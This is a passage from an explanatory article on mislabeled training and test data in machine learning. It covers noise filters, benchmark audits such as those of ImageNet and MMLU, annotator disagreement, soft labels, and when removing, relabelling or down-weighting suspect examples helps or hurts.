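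Without any clean labels, the results were worse still. When the validation labels came from the same rules as the training labels, the methods barely improved on the rules and did no better than with randomly chosen settings. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues had found that noisy validation labels were good enough for deciding when to stop training BERT if the errors were random. The two findings are compatible because random errors lower every model's validation score in a similar way, which preserves the ranking, while a systematic error raises the score of a model that has learned it.

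There are several replies to this criticism. Zhu, Shen and colleagues, who made it, accept that a known noise rate could replace clean validation data for some methods, and that noisy labels may be more useful in languages without strong pretrained models. They also tested only labels from existing benchmarks, mostly produced by simple rules, and not labels from language models. Some newer filters, such as the label-swap audit, need no clean labels and still improved accuracy on CIFAR-10N, at least for networks that had memorised their labels.

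### Filters for satellite and aerial images

Researchers in applied fields still rely heavily on injected errors. In *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing*, Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher (2026) tested three filters on two collections of overhead images, UCMerced and EuroSAT. The filters were confident learning, the area under the margin, and TopoFilter, which keeps the largest connected cluster of examples in each class. Both collections have carefully checked labels, so the researchers could plant errors at rates from 10% to 70%. They then filtered the images and trained on those that remained.

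| Noise rate | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain in accuracy, in points | 2.6 | 11.2 | 15.5 | 4.1 |

At 10% noise, the errors had lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on average, so filtering recovered most of the loss. At 70% noise, some filters kept less than a tenth of the training images, and accuracy fell. Accuracy also tended to fall at this rate when images from each class were mislabeled as only a few other classes, which is the setting closest to how people confuse classes.

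None of the filters was a safe choice. TopoFilter gave the best accuracy in 11 of 24 settings and the worst in 9. Confident learning had the lowest recall in 23 settings but the lowest accuracy in only 7, so finding more errors did not reliably produce a better classifier. Kröber and colleagues call for tests with instance-dependent errors. The results on news articles and product titles suggest that those tests would show smaller gains.

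### When the trusted label is debatable

Some of the "mistakes" in these benchmarks are defensible answers. CIFAR-100 includes photos of a man holding a flatfish, and the official label for these photos is "flatfish". Many workers chose "man", which is also one of the 100 classes, but their answer counts as wrong.

The news topics overlap too. A story about a technology company, for example, could reasonably be labeled business or technology. One annotator for NoisyAG-News found 93% of the business articles, but only 53% of the articles this person labeled business were officially in that category. Another found just 29% of the business articles, with 83% precision. The two seem to have defined the topics differently.

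The test labels follow the official convention, so a model that learns the annotators' convention loses accuracy even where theirs is just as sensible. Some of the extra damage from natural errors, compared with injected ones, may therefore come from disagreement about what the classes mean. Injected errors rarely reflect such disagreement, because they usually give an example a label that nobody would defend.

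AlleNoise includes only the wrong labels that somebody noticed, and its correct labels belong to popular products, so it misses unreported errors on obscure products. Allegro's software also translated the product titles from Polish, which may have blurred some distinctions between categories.

The range of data is also narrow. Most benchmarks with natural errors consist of images, and the photos in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N are only 32 pixels wide, so workers sometimes had to guess what a blurry photo showed. The text benchmarks cover mainly news topics and product listings. Radiologists have expert knowledge and detailed scans, so their mistakes may follow quite a different pattern.

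## Asking people again: audits and repeated annotation

Checking every label in a large dataset is expensive. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) give the example of Civil Comments, a dataset of about two million online comments that Jigsaw, a Google unit, had people judge in seven categories. At 1.5 cents per judgement, ten judgements per comment in each category would cost about two million dollars. To spend less, researchers use audits or repeated annotation. In an audit, a model flags suspect labels and people check only those. In repeated annotation, many people label the same items, usually a small part of a dataset, so that researchers can measure how far they agree.

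### An audit of ten test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller audited the test sets of ten widely used datasets. They flagged labels with confident learning, which gives each class its own confidence threshold, and showed flagged examples to Mechanical Turk workers. Five workers reviewed each example and chose the given label, the model's suggested label, both, or neither. If fewer than three chose the given label alone, the given label counted as an error.

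| Test set | Flags checked | Confirmed as errors | Share confirmed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 275 | 54 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (photos) | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (photos) | 2,360 | 458 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (photos) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% | 10.12% |
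| 20news (online posts) | 93 | 82 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 1,000 | 732 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sounds) | 307 | 275 | 90% | 1.35% |

On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, and the estimated error rate was 3.3%. Precision was lowest on the digits and photos whose labels had very few errors. Some of the false alarms were unusual but correctly labelled pictures, such as part of an old sewing machine or an airplane photographed from its own cockpit.

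"Error" is a broad term here. Of the 2,916 ImageNet errors, only 1,428 had a replacement label that most workers agreed on. In 597 cases most workers chose both labels, in 293 most chose neither, and in 598 no answer had a majority. For the film reviews, 552 of the 725 errors had no majority answer. Requiring three of five votes to keep a label also makes some ambiguous examples look like errors by chance. If 55% of careful annotators would choose the given label, a random panel of five will give it fewer than three votes 41% of the time.

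### The errors that nobody flagged

Checking only the flagged labels measures precision but not recall. Northcutt and colleagues also checked labels that the model accepted, which is unusual. Experts reviewed one flagged and one unflagged image from nearly every ImageNet class and spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with 5 seconds for the Turk workers. They found something wrong with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones.

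Confident learning had flagged only 11% of the images, so most of the errors were among the rest. The flagged errors make up about 4.5% of all images (11% × 41%) and the unflagged ones about 14% (89% × 16%), so recall was roughly 24%. Northcutt and colleagues therefore estimated that ImageNet's true error rate was closer to 20% than 6%. But in more than half of the unflagged errors, both the given label and the model's suggestion applied to the photo. If we count only errors with one clear replacement label, recall rises to about 40%.

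Even relabelling a whole dataset does not settle its error rate. Guo compared two efforts to re-annotate ImageNet's entire validation set. The first, which used boxes around objects, found 11.1% of the original labels wrong. The second, in which people accepted or rejected classes proposed by models, found 15.7% wrong. The two efforts agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images, which implies that only about 6% of the labels were judged wrong in both.

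An auditor who wants to estimate recall can also check a random sample of the unflagged labels. If 3% of them are wrong, a sample of 400 will contain about 12 errors, and the 95% confidence interval will run from about 1% to 5%. That estimate is imprecise, but it would show whether the audit had missed a few errors or many.

### Do corrected labels change which model is best?

Correcting the ImageNet labels hardly changed the ranking of the 34 networks that Northcutt and colleagues compared. But the order nearly reversed when they tested only on the images with a clear replacement label. On these images, NASNet, a large network, ranked first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first.

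They suggest that larger networks are better at learning the annotators' systematic mistakes. When they randomly removed correctly labelled test images, raising the share of originally mislabelled ones from 2.9% to 9%, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50. I would not put much weight on the size of the reversal, though.

The test consists of images for which a ResNet-50's prediction differed from the label and people then accepted the prediction. This selection favours networks that make similar predictions, and ResNet-50 itself rose to second place.

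Other audits also found mostly small changes. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that an earlier model could not classify. Guo found that 32% of its images from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. Scoring the models against the classes people found in each image changed the best model's accuracy by about one point and moved each of the top ten models by at most two places. But when researchers at Stanford AI Lab corrected GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the language model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place.

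Wrong labels matter most when the models are nearly perfect. Suppose 3% of a test's official answers are wrong, and model A solves 99% of the correctly labelled questions while model B solves 97%. If A gives the right answer wherever the official one is wrong, it scores about 96%. If B has memorised the official answers to those questions, it scores about 97% and looks better than A.

### Auditing by agreement between models

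Some audits, like consensus filters, flag a label only when several models contradict it. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, did this with two of the most accurate ImageNet models on half of the validation set. Their method flagged 994 images that confident learning did not, and confident learning flagged 82 that theirs did not. Judging from a sample that people checked, 66.5% of the 994 and 53.7% of the 82 were real errors. Precision fell as they accepted less confident predictions to flag more images.

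The checkers saw the models' predictions next to each photo, which may have made them more likely to agree with the models. After cleaning, a combination of two other strong models scored 96.3%, up from 90.1%. Part of that gain probably comes from removing hard photos, since strong models tend to fail on the same photos.

Agreement has worked better on exam questions. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, long a standard test of language models. In one question about which factor is biotic, meaning related to living things, the official answer is the destruction of the ozone layer. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) points out that the right option is a sudden fall in animal food. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) introduced MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,700 MMLU questions that people rechecked. The paper estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions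 contain an error, and it found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked.

In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released a preprint that compares MMLU's official answers with those of twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all twelve models agreed on an answer other than the official one for 69 of 5,406 questions. The official answer was wrong for 63 of them, and the other six remain unresolved. MMLU-Redux had already found 34 of the 63 errors. One disputed question is about what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The official answer is that both fall, but GDP counts domestic production, so the import leaves it unchanged.

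Precision was therefore at least 63 out of 69, or 91%. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 cases. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and the experts chose a different option for the other. Recall was much lower, at 40%. MMLU-Redux had corrected the official answers to 85 of the questions, and the twelve models unanimously rejected only 34 of those official answers.

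The 91% is well above the 61% Guo found for images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. One likely reason is that an exam question usually has one right answer, whereas a photo can show several objects. Another is that the image classifiers learned from labels made the same way as the ones they were checking, while language models can draw on textbooks and other sources.

### Models that share a mistake

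Agreement between twelve models would be very strong evidence for their shared answer if their errors were independent. Suppose three models each miss 30% of four-option questions and choose evenly among the wrong options. All three would pick the same wrong option on 3 × 0.1³ = 0.3% of questions. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) tested three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. On 117 questions (7.8%), all three chose the same option, and it differed from the official answer.

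Either many official answers are wrong or the models share mistakes. When two of the models were both marked wrong, they chose the same option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% after the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. Some of this agreement must come from questions where the models were right and the official answer was wrong, so the models share mistakes less often than these percentages suggest. Degtiarev and colleagues call the flagged questions candidates for human review, not errors.

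Shared mistakes also lower recall, because the models will not flag a wrong answer if they make the same mistake as the person who wrote it. The same problem arises when a model replaces the human checker. Guo had an annotator label images from ImageNet-A, another benchmark of hard photos, without seeing the official labels. The annotator's answers implied that 10% of the official labels were wrong. Two models acting as judges found only 4% and missed most of the errors the annotator had found.

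*From Small to Large* (2026) used a language model to check the official answers to 612 medical questions, chosen mainly because leading models disagreed on them or all twelve models tested had missed them. The checker flagged 136 answers. A second reviewer, told to defend the official answer, re-examined each flag, and 125 stood. Removing those questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged.

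Among the 445 questions on which the leading models disagreed, 60 flags were upheld. The official answer was wrong for only four of these questions and outdated for two. The other 54 were ambiguous or flawed, or had another answer that was just as defensible, so replacing the official answer with the models' answer would not fix them.

### Audits of safety data

People who label conversations as harmful or harmless have no reference that gives the right answers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues audited 11 datasets used to train language models to be harmless and estimated that 6.16% of the labels were wrong on average. The rate ranged from 2.2% for obscenity in Civil Comments to 15.1% for a set of conversations from Anthropic. Some errors are clear, such as an "unsafe" label on a conversation in which the assistant only tells the user that hacking Amazon to get free books is illegal. Others are debatable,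 such as the original annotators' judgment that a comment calling an analogy "silly and flawed" is toxic.

The percentages come from an algorithm, and people did not verify all the flags. The algorithm estimates the noise rate from how often similar texts have the same label. In a simplified version with two classes, each label is wrong with probability r, so two texts with the same true label have matching labels with probability

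(1 − r)² + r².

If 82% of neighbouring pairs match, the formula gives a noise rate of 10%. But in a region where careful annotators split 55 to 45, only 50.5% of pairs match, and the formula gives a noise rate of 45% even if nobody has made a mistake. Zhu, Wang and colleagues note that some annotators call a post harmful only if it contains explicitly offensive words, while others include milder trolling. Comparing neighbours doesn't distinguish such differences in standards from carelessness.

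### Disagreement that more annotators do not remove

When more people are asked to label the same item, most should give the same answer, with a few scattered mistakes, if the original disagreement came only from carelessness, but the split should remain if people read the item differently.

It is hard to distinguish the two cases with only a handful of labels. Suppose 60% of annotators would call a photo a cat. With five answers, the standard error of the measured share is 22 percentage points, so a 60/40 split is hard to tell from 80/20. With 50 answers, it is 7 points. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust*, therefore collected about 50 answers per photo for CIFAR-10H. Li and colleagues later used this dataset to test their audit on disputed photos. By Guo's count, the most common answer differs from the official label for only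 0.8% of photos. People agree almost completely on most photos and disagree mainly on a few.

Disagreement is more common in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, given "A man is holding a violin on a stage", some people will say that "A man is performing" follows because they assume he is about to play, while others will object that he might be tuning the violin.

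Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took about 500 sentence pairs from existing datasets and collected 50 ratings of each on a sliding scale. They then tested whether one bell curve or several fitted the ratings better. For about a fifth of the pairs, the ratings formed more than one group, so the average described an opinion that few raters held. The disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings and varied the amount of context. The uncertainty in the models' predictions did not match the raters' disagreement, so a model's confidence is not a good estimate of how many people would agree with it.

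Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced a larger dataset, ChaosNLI, in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* It contains 100 answers for each of 4,645 items. They found that the best models of the time were almost perfect on items with high human agreement but barely better than guessing on items with low agreement, so average accuracy on such a benchmark depends heavily on how many disputed items it contains. ChaosNLI does not show how common disagreement is, because many of its items were drawn from those that had already split the original annotators.

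Raters also disagree about text quality. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined three benchmarks that test how well language models can stand in for human raters. Depending on the benchmark and criterion, raters reached only partial consensus on 29–60% of the items and low consensus on 3–50%.

### How an audit can delete legitimate answers

Human confirmation does not prevent a filter from removing minority answers, because the people doing the checking will mostly hold the majority view. Take 10,000 hypothetical comments with one label each:

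- 8,000 are clear, and 5% of their labels are slips, which makes 400 errors.
- 2,000 are ambiguous. Careful annotators split 70 to 30 on each of them, so about 600 have the minority label, and none of those labels is a slip.

Suppose an ideal filter that predicts the majority answer flags 1,000 labels, of which 400 are errors and 600 are valid minority labels. Five new annotators then check each flagged label, and we delete it if fewer than three support it. Even if they reject all 400 errors, they will also reject 84% of the minority labels, or about 500 more. The audit would then show that annotators confirmed 90% of the flags, although only 40% were errors.

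The next table shows the effect on a model that learns each group's label frequencies exactly. The loss is the cross-entropy on new answers from careful annotators.

| Training labels | Probability of the correct label, clear comments | Probability of the majority label, ambiguous comments | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 95% | 70% | 0.16 |
| Confirmed flags deleted | 100% | 93% | 0.17 |
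| Only the slips deleted | 100% | 70% | 0.12 |

The model's most likely answer is the same in every row, so accuracy does not change. The audit improves the probabilities for clear comments but worsens them for ambiguous ones, and the overall loss rises slightly. Deleting only the slips would reduce the loss by a quarter, but that requires a way to recognise them.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

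*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) was designed to separate annotation errors from legitimate variation. Four annotators relabelled 500 sentence pairs and explained each label they gave. In a second round, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, which produced 7,732 judgements of 1,933 explanations. A label counts as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer accepts any of the reasons given for it. If two annotators give different labels and both stand by their reasons, the difference counts as legitimate variation.

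This definition does not depend on how many people chose a label, so a minority answer can be valid. But someone who misunderstands a word the same way both times will approve their own mistake. The dataset is also small, with four annotators and 500 items.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether automatic methods could find the errors. Standard detectors, including ones based on training history, did significantly worse than the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 did best of the automatic methods, but worse than people. Most detectors rely on a model's probabilities, which tend to be low for both mistakes and reasonable minority answers. A language model can also read the explanation for a label. The language models tested were from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

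### Training on soft labels

Instead of choosing one answer for an ambiguous item, we can train on the share of annotators who gave each answer. If a share q of annotators chose each class c, and the model gives that class a probability p, the loss is

−Σ q_c log p_c,

which is lowest when p equals q for every class. This is exactly the average of the ordinary losses on the individual answers. Training on 50 separate answers to a photo therefore has the same effect as training on their soft label, and one randomly chosen answer per photo has the same effect on average, but with more random error. Uncleaned single labels thus already contain the pattern of disagreement, spread across similar examples.

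Soft labels also help when a network memorises its training labels. If 60% of people call a photo a cat and 40% call it a dog, a network that memorises the single label "dog" predicts the minority answer with full confidence, while one that memorises the soft label predicts 60% cat and 40% dog, which matches people's answers. Peterson and colleagues found that networks trained on the CIFAR-10H answers did better on photos from other datasets than networks trained on single labels, and were more robust to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to mislead the network.

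The main drawback is cost. At the rate paid for CIFAR-10N, labelling 50,000 photos once costs $150 and labelling them 50 times costs $7,500. Most of that money would go on photos whose labels nobody disputes. It would make more sense to label everything once or twice and collect further answers only where annotators disagree with each other or with a model. Soft labels also preserve mistakes, though a few do little harm. If 5% of answers are careless, a clear photo of a cat still gets a target of about 95% cat.

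### Noise or information

Researchers have good reasons to treat disagreement as noise in some tasks. A moderator must either remove a comment or leave it up, and a test is easier to score if each question has one answer. Some disagreement also disappears when people look again. The experts who reviewed ImageNet for Northcutt and colleagues initially agreed on 77% of the images, and reached a joint decision on the rest after looking at them together. Some may have given way to their colleagues, but others had probably missed something in the photo.

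For inference, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argue instead that models should predict the whole range of plausible human judgements. Their evidence is strong for that task, because the disagreements persisted after remedies that should have removed noise. Scoring against a single official label therefore penalises a model for giving an answer that many careful readers would give. On an item with a 55/45 split, even a model that always picks the majority answer will match a randomly chosen annotator only 55% of the time.

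The choice depends on why people disagree, which can't be determined by counting votes. If you ask 100 members of the public a virology question, they may split 55 to 45 even though only one answer is correct. A soft label would record their lack of knowledge, and a virologist's single answer would be better. There is no such expert on whether a joke is offensive, so replacing the split with one answer means deciding whose standard the model should learn.

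## What is lost when suspect examples are removed

Removing a flagged example can keep a wrong label out of training, but if the label was right, the model loses a correct example. The squared rule for two classes accounts for both effects by treating n labels with noise rate r as worth about n(1 − 2r)² clean ones. By this rule, filtering the 10,000 photos, 20% of which were mislabeled, raised their value from 3,600 clean labels to 6,480.

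The gain is much smaller when most labels are already right. Suppose only 300 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, and a filter flags 300 labels, half of them wrongly. The photos are worth 10,000 × 0.94² = 8,836 before filtering. Removal leaves 9,700 photos with 150 wrong labels, worth about 9,110. Labelling another 310 photos at the same noise rate would have given the same gain.

### The price of a wrong flag

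With c correct labels and w wrong ones, the rule is the same as (c − w)²/(c + w). This gives a price, in clean examples, for removing one more label:

| | 3% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a wrong label | +2.8 | +1.6 |
| Removing a correct label | −1.0 | −0.8 |

Removing suspect examples helps if the filter's precision is above 25% plus half the noise rate, which is 26.5% at 3% noise and 35% at 20% noise. A filter can therefore help even when most of the examples it flags are correctly labeled, as Brodley and Friedl's majority filter did with 40% precision on satellite data.

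The effect on accuracy depends on how much the model could still gain from more data. In the theory, the error due to limited data shrinks with the square root of the number of clean examples. If that error is 4 points before filtering, the first filter lowers it by about 1 point and the second by 0.06. The second gain would be too small to notice, because accuracy measured on 10,000 test photos typically varies by around 0.3 points by chance.

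### Rare examples

A filter flags labels to which a model assigns low probability, and a correct label is more likely to be flagged if the example is rare or close to the boundary between classes. The rule is therefore wrong to assume that the correct labels a filter discards are a random sample of all the correct ones. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2022) warn in *Self-Filtering* that small-loss selection discards many examples near the boundary, which reduces accuracy on new data. Their method stores the model's past predictions for each example and flags examples whose predictions fluctuate.

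Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured what unusual examples are worth. They score how far a network memorises a training example, whether its label is right or wrong, as

(chance that a network trained with the example predicts its label) − (chance that a network trained without it does).

Computing this exactly would take millions of training runs, so they trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training photos. For each training photo, they compared how well the networks that had seen it and those that had not classified it. Comparing the same two groups on a test photo shows how much that training photo influences the networks' predictions for the test photo.

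Training photos with high scores were a mixture of mislabelled, ambiguous and merely unusual ones. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training photos scored at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random photos lowered it by 2.6 points. As a group, the high-scoring photos therefore helped accuracy more than random ones did, even though some were mislabelled.

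On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang looked for memorised training photos that raised accuracy on a test photo of the same class by at least 15 points. They found 1,015 such pairs, which involved 888 of the 10,000 test photos. Of these, 774 depended on a single training photo in this way. They then trained networks without the training photos in these pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set:

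| | All training photos | Without the influential ones |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all test photos | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| Accuracy on the 888 affected photos | 72.1% | 45.4% |

Networks trained on a random 70% of the data scored 72.3%. Removing about 1,000 influential photos therefore lowered the score two thirds as much as removing 15,000 random ones.

This is close to a worst case, because Feldman and Zhang picked the photos for their effect on this test set. A minority of the pairs were also near-duplicates, which are common in CIFAR-100. On MNIST, where the digits vary little, they found only 35 pairs.

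Removing suspect examples can discard correct labels from the long tail of rare kinds of example, many of which appear only once in a training set. Suppose a dataset contains one photo of a hairless cat, labelled "cat". No similar photo can confirm the label, so a filter will probably flag it. Yet if 20% of labels are wrong at random, this one still has an 80% chance of being right, and without it the model must guess about hairless cats. A learner can't tell such a photo from a mislabelled photo of something equally strange, so it may have to memorise both to do well on rare cases.

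On CIFAR-100, influential photos that made up 1% of the training set contributed about 1.25 points. At that rate, if five of the 150 correct photos that the second filter discards were influential, losing them would roughly cancel its 0.06-point gain. The first filter discards 400 correct photos, and about 80 of them would have to be influential to cancel its 1-point gain.

### Keeping hard examples or easy ones

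Data pruning removes examples to save computing time, not because their labels are suspect. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) analyses it for a perceptron, a simple linear classifier. The results of briefly training one perceptron are used to score how hard each example is, and a second perceptron trains only on a chosen share of the examples. Keeping the hardest examples works best when data is plentiful, because the model learns the easy ones readily anyway, but keeping the easiest works better when data is scarce.

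A noise filter keeps the easy examples, so it discards the most useful ones when data are plentiful and the labels are correct.

Chaudhry and colleagues argue that failing to catch a wrong label often does more harm than discarding a correct one, especially in large datasets with redundant examples. In their test on chest X-rays with 10% wrong labels, cleaning with their high-recall detector reduced test errors more than five times as much as cleaning with confident learning. Their argument holds for typical examples, because many others can take their place, but not for an example with no near equivalent, however large the dataset is.

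Detectors may perform poorly on small datasets. Chaudhry and colleagues also tried theirs on 546 breast images with 5% wrong labels. With one pretrained network, recall was 4% and precision was 5%. With another, recall was 7% and precision was 29%. The break-even precision at this noise rate is 27.5%, so removing the flagged images would have been harmful with the first network and nearly pointless with the second.

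### Small classes and minority groups

A filter can discard few correct labels overall but many from one class. If it discards 2% of the correct labels in a class of 9,000 examples and 40% in a class of 1,000, it loses less than 6% of all the correct labels. Chibane and colleagues found that uncalibrated detectors are prone to this.

*Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (2021) measured how removing suspect examples affects fairness between groups. It flipped some training labels and then trained a linear classifier on only the examples with the smallest losses. Accuracy rose, but the groups' error rates and rates of positive predictions grew further apart.

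Methods designed to help minority groups have the reverse problem of emphasizing mislabeled examples. Some of them retrain on the examples that a first model misclassifies, since these may include a neglected group. Suppose 500 of 10,000 examples belong to a minority, and the first model misclassifies 250 of them. If 10% of labels are wrong, the retraining set will also include up to 950 mislabeled majority examples, nearly four times as many.

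*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) found this pattern in practice. The misclassified set included the minority examples at every noise level, but mislabelled majority examples increasingly outnumbered them as noise rose. A loss designed to tolerate noise did not help, because the model's predictions still differed from the wrong labels, so the mislabelled examples still counted as misclassified.

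Two remedies use additional trusted labels. *DRoP* (2024) sets a quota for each class based on its error rate on held-out data, then prunes at random within the class. This made accuracy more even across classes than training on the full dataset did. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) learns a weight for each example from a trusted set that also records group membership. Most correctly labelled minority examples got high weights and nearly all mislabelled ones got weights close to zero, a distinction that a filter based only on losses can't make. Accuracy for the worst-off group fell only slightly, even with 40% of the labels outside the trusted set corrupted.

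### Removing apps from the Google Play data

Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026), in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, tested removing suspect examples on a dataset of 870,514 apps. An app is labeled "removed" if it disappeared from the store between two observations and "stable" if it was still there. The model should predict which apps Google will take down for breaking its rules. But a game that its developer withdraws voluntarily is also labeled "removed", and a spam app that Google has not yet caught is labeled "stable".

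They used three detectors. Isolation Forest flags apps that are unusual for their label. Neighbourhood disagreement, like Wilson's procedure, flags an app if most of its nearest neighbours have the other label. Prediction inconsistency flags an app if a linear classifier that wasn't trained on it predicts the other label. They dropped the flagged apps from the 609,359 training apps, trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and tested it on 261,155 other apps. The AUC here is the chance that the model ranks a random removed app above a random stable one.

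| Apps removed from training | Share of training set | AUC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.7927 | |
| Flagged by all three detectors | 0.9% | 0.7924 | −0.0003 |
| Isolation Forest | 5% | 0.7909 | −0.0018 |
| Neighbourhood disagreement | 27% | 0.7879 | −0.0048 |
| Prediction inconsistency | 30% | 0.7695 | −0.0232 |
| Flagged by any detector | 45% | 0.7709 | −0.0218 |

All 16 settings tried lowered the AUC. A second training procedure gave the same pattern. Switching the labels of apps that all three detectors had flagged did not help either. In three settings, it changed the AUC by −0.0006, +0.0001 and −0.0055.

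The researchers ran no significance tests, and the smallest differences could be chance. The largest are too big to be chance on a test set of this size, and having less training data doesn't explain them. With the second procedure, models trained on unfiltered samples of 2,000 apps scored 0.774, while models trained on samples of 100,000 with everything flagged by prediction inconsistency removed scored 0.769. That filter kept only apps whose labels a linear classifier could predict, so XGBoost lost the examples it needed to learn anything more complicated. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues also suggest this explanation.

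It is less clear whether the flagged labels were wrong. A model trained only on 3,021 apps that all three detectors flagged scored 0.25, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The researchers take this as strong evidence of inconsistent labels. But two of the detectors select apps because their labels contradict the usual pattern, so a model trained on those apps would learn the reverse pattern even if every label were correct.

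The malware tools VirusTotal and Quark Engine provide better evidence. Apps flagged by all three detectors were only 0.43 times as common as expected among the removed apps that both tools most clearly rated as risky. This suggests that many of the flagged removals were unrelated to malware, though Google also removes apps for spam and other violations that such tools miss. For stable apps, the tools gave no useful signal after the researchers adjusted for app age.

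The test labels come from the same process as the training labels, so a model scores higher for predicting voluntary withdrawals as well as Google's decisions. The study shows that these filters do not help predict which apps disappear. Testing whether they help predict enforcement would require a test set with verified reasons for removal.

Whether removal helps or harms can also depend on the detector. *SELECT* (2025) removed increasing numbers of suspect labels before training models that read text in photos. Accuracy rose consistently with the paper's own detector but fell with most of the comparison methods, which included random removal. The paper's detector beat one comparison method by only about 0.3 points.

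### Examples in a prompt

Removal also did not help in a setting with no training. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, studied models that choose from a list of options, such as where to route a customer's message. Before each request, a program searches a pool of labelled texts for similar examples and adds them to the prompt. In an early screening test, Bodner removed examples from the pool if their labels differed from the answers the model gave when its prompt contained no examples. Accuracy was 80.0% with the reduced pool and 80.2% with the full pool.

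A likely reason is that an example helps most when the model would otherwise get it wrong. A filter that removes examples whose labels the model disagrees with would therefore discard the most informative correct labels along with the wrong ones. The screening result comes without a margin of error, so screening could have a small effect in either direction.

In this setting, plausible wrong labels on 30% of the pool lowered accuracy by 7.0 points. Correcting a random tenth of the pool recovered 0.7 points, a tenth of the loss. Correcting the tenth that the searches retrieved most often recovered 1.0 point, which was not clearly better than correcting a random tenth.

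Bodner also compared deletion with mislabelling, using requests that showed three correct examples. On average, deleting examples lowered performance by 13.1 points less than giving them wrong labels. But deleting the last correct example lowered performance by 10.1 points more than deleting the second, because nothing was left to take its place. Bodner advises dropping an example if a person has judged it doubtful.

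### Removing, relabelling, down-weighting or checking

The squared rule can also be used to compare ways of treating the same flags. The table gives the value of each of the two hypothetical datasets, measured in clean examples. With two classes, relabelling an example means switching it to the other class.

| Treatment of flagged labels | 20% noise, 2,000 flags, 80% of them wrong | 3% noise, 300 flags, 50% of them wrong |
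|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 3,600 | 8,836 |
| Give them half weight | 5,125 | 9,039 |
| Remove them | 6,480 | 9,109 |
| Relabel them automatically | 7,056 | 8,836 |
| Have people correct them | 8,464 | 9,409 |

Automatic relabelling needs more precise flags than removal does, because changing a correct label both loses a good example and adds a wrong one. With two classes and a small number of flags, relabelling is better than removal if precision exceeds 75% minus half the noise rate, which is 65% at 20% noise and 73.5% at 3%. With more classes, the required precision is higher, since the new label can be wrong even when the flag is right. Pickler and colleagues point out that their benchmark leaves out this risk because it assumes perfect relabelling.

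Down-weighting flagged examples is a good choice when a filter flags more correct labels than wrong ones. The best weight for a flagged group is proportional to its share of correct labels minus its share of wrong ones. If half of the flagged labels are wrong, the difference is zero and removal is the best choice. If only 30% are wrong, the difference is 70% minus 30%, so each flagged example should get about 40% of the weight of a clean example.

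*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used four language models, each with several prompts, to relabel texts that were already labelled for consistency with a source document. Experts then checked disagreements between the models and the original labels in four test sets, and found that between 28% and 62% were errors in the original labels. Under the rule for relabelling, those shares are too low to replace labels automatically, but the share was higher when the models were more confident.

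The researchers then fine-tuned a smaller model after either removing or switching the training labels that the language models flagged as wrong. Both methods improved the results significantly once the confidence threshold was high enough. At high confidence, switching labels worked better than removing them. When the researchers instead picked labels at random, removing them worked better than switching them, because most were correct.

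Correction can bring large gains when many labels are wrong. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) reports that automatically correcting a dataset with 44.1% wrong labels raised a model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 42%. In another setting, rival methods produced better models. The paper concludes that the benefit depends on both a method's overall accuracy and which labels it corrects.

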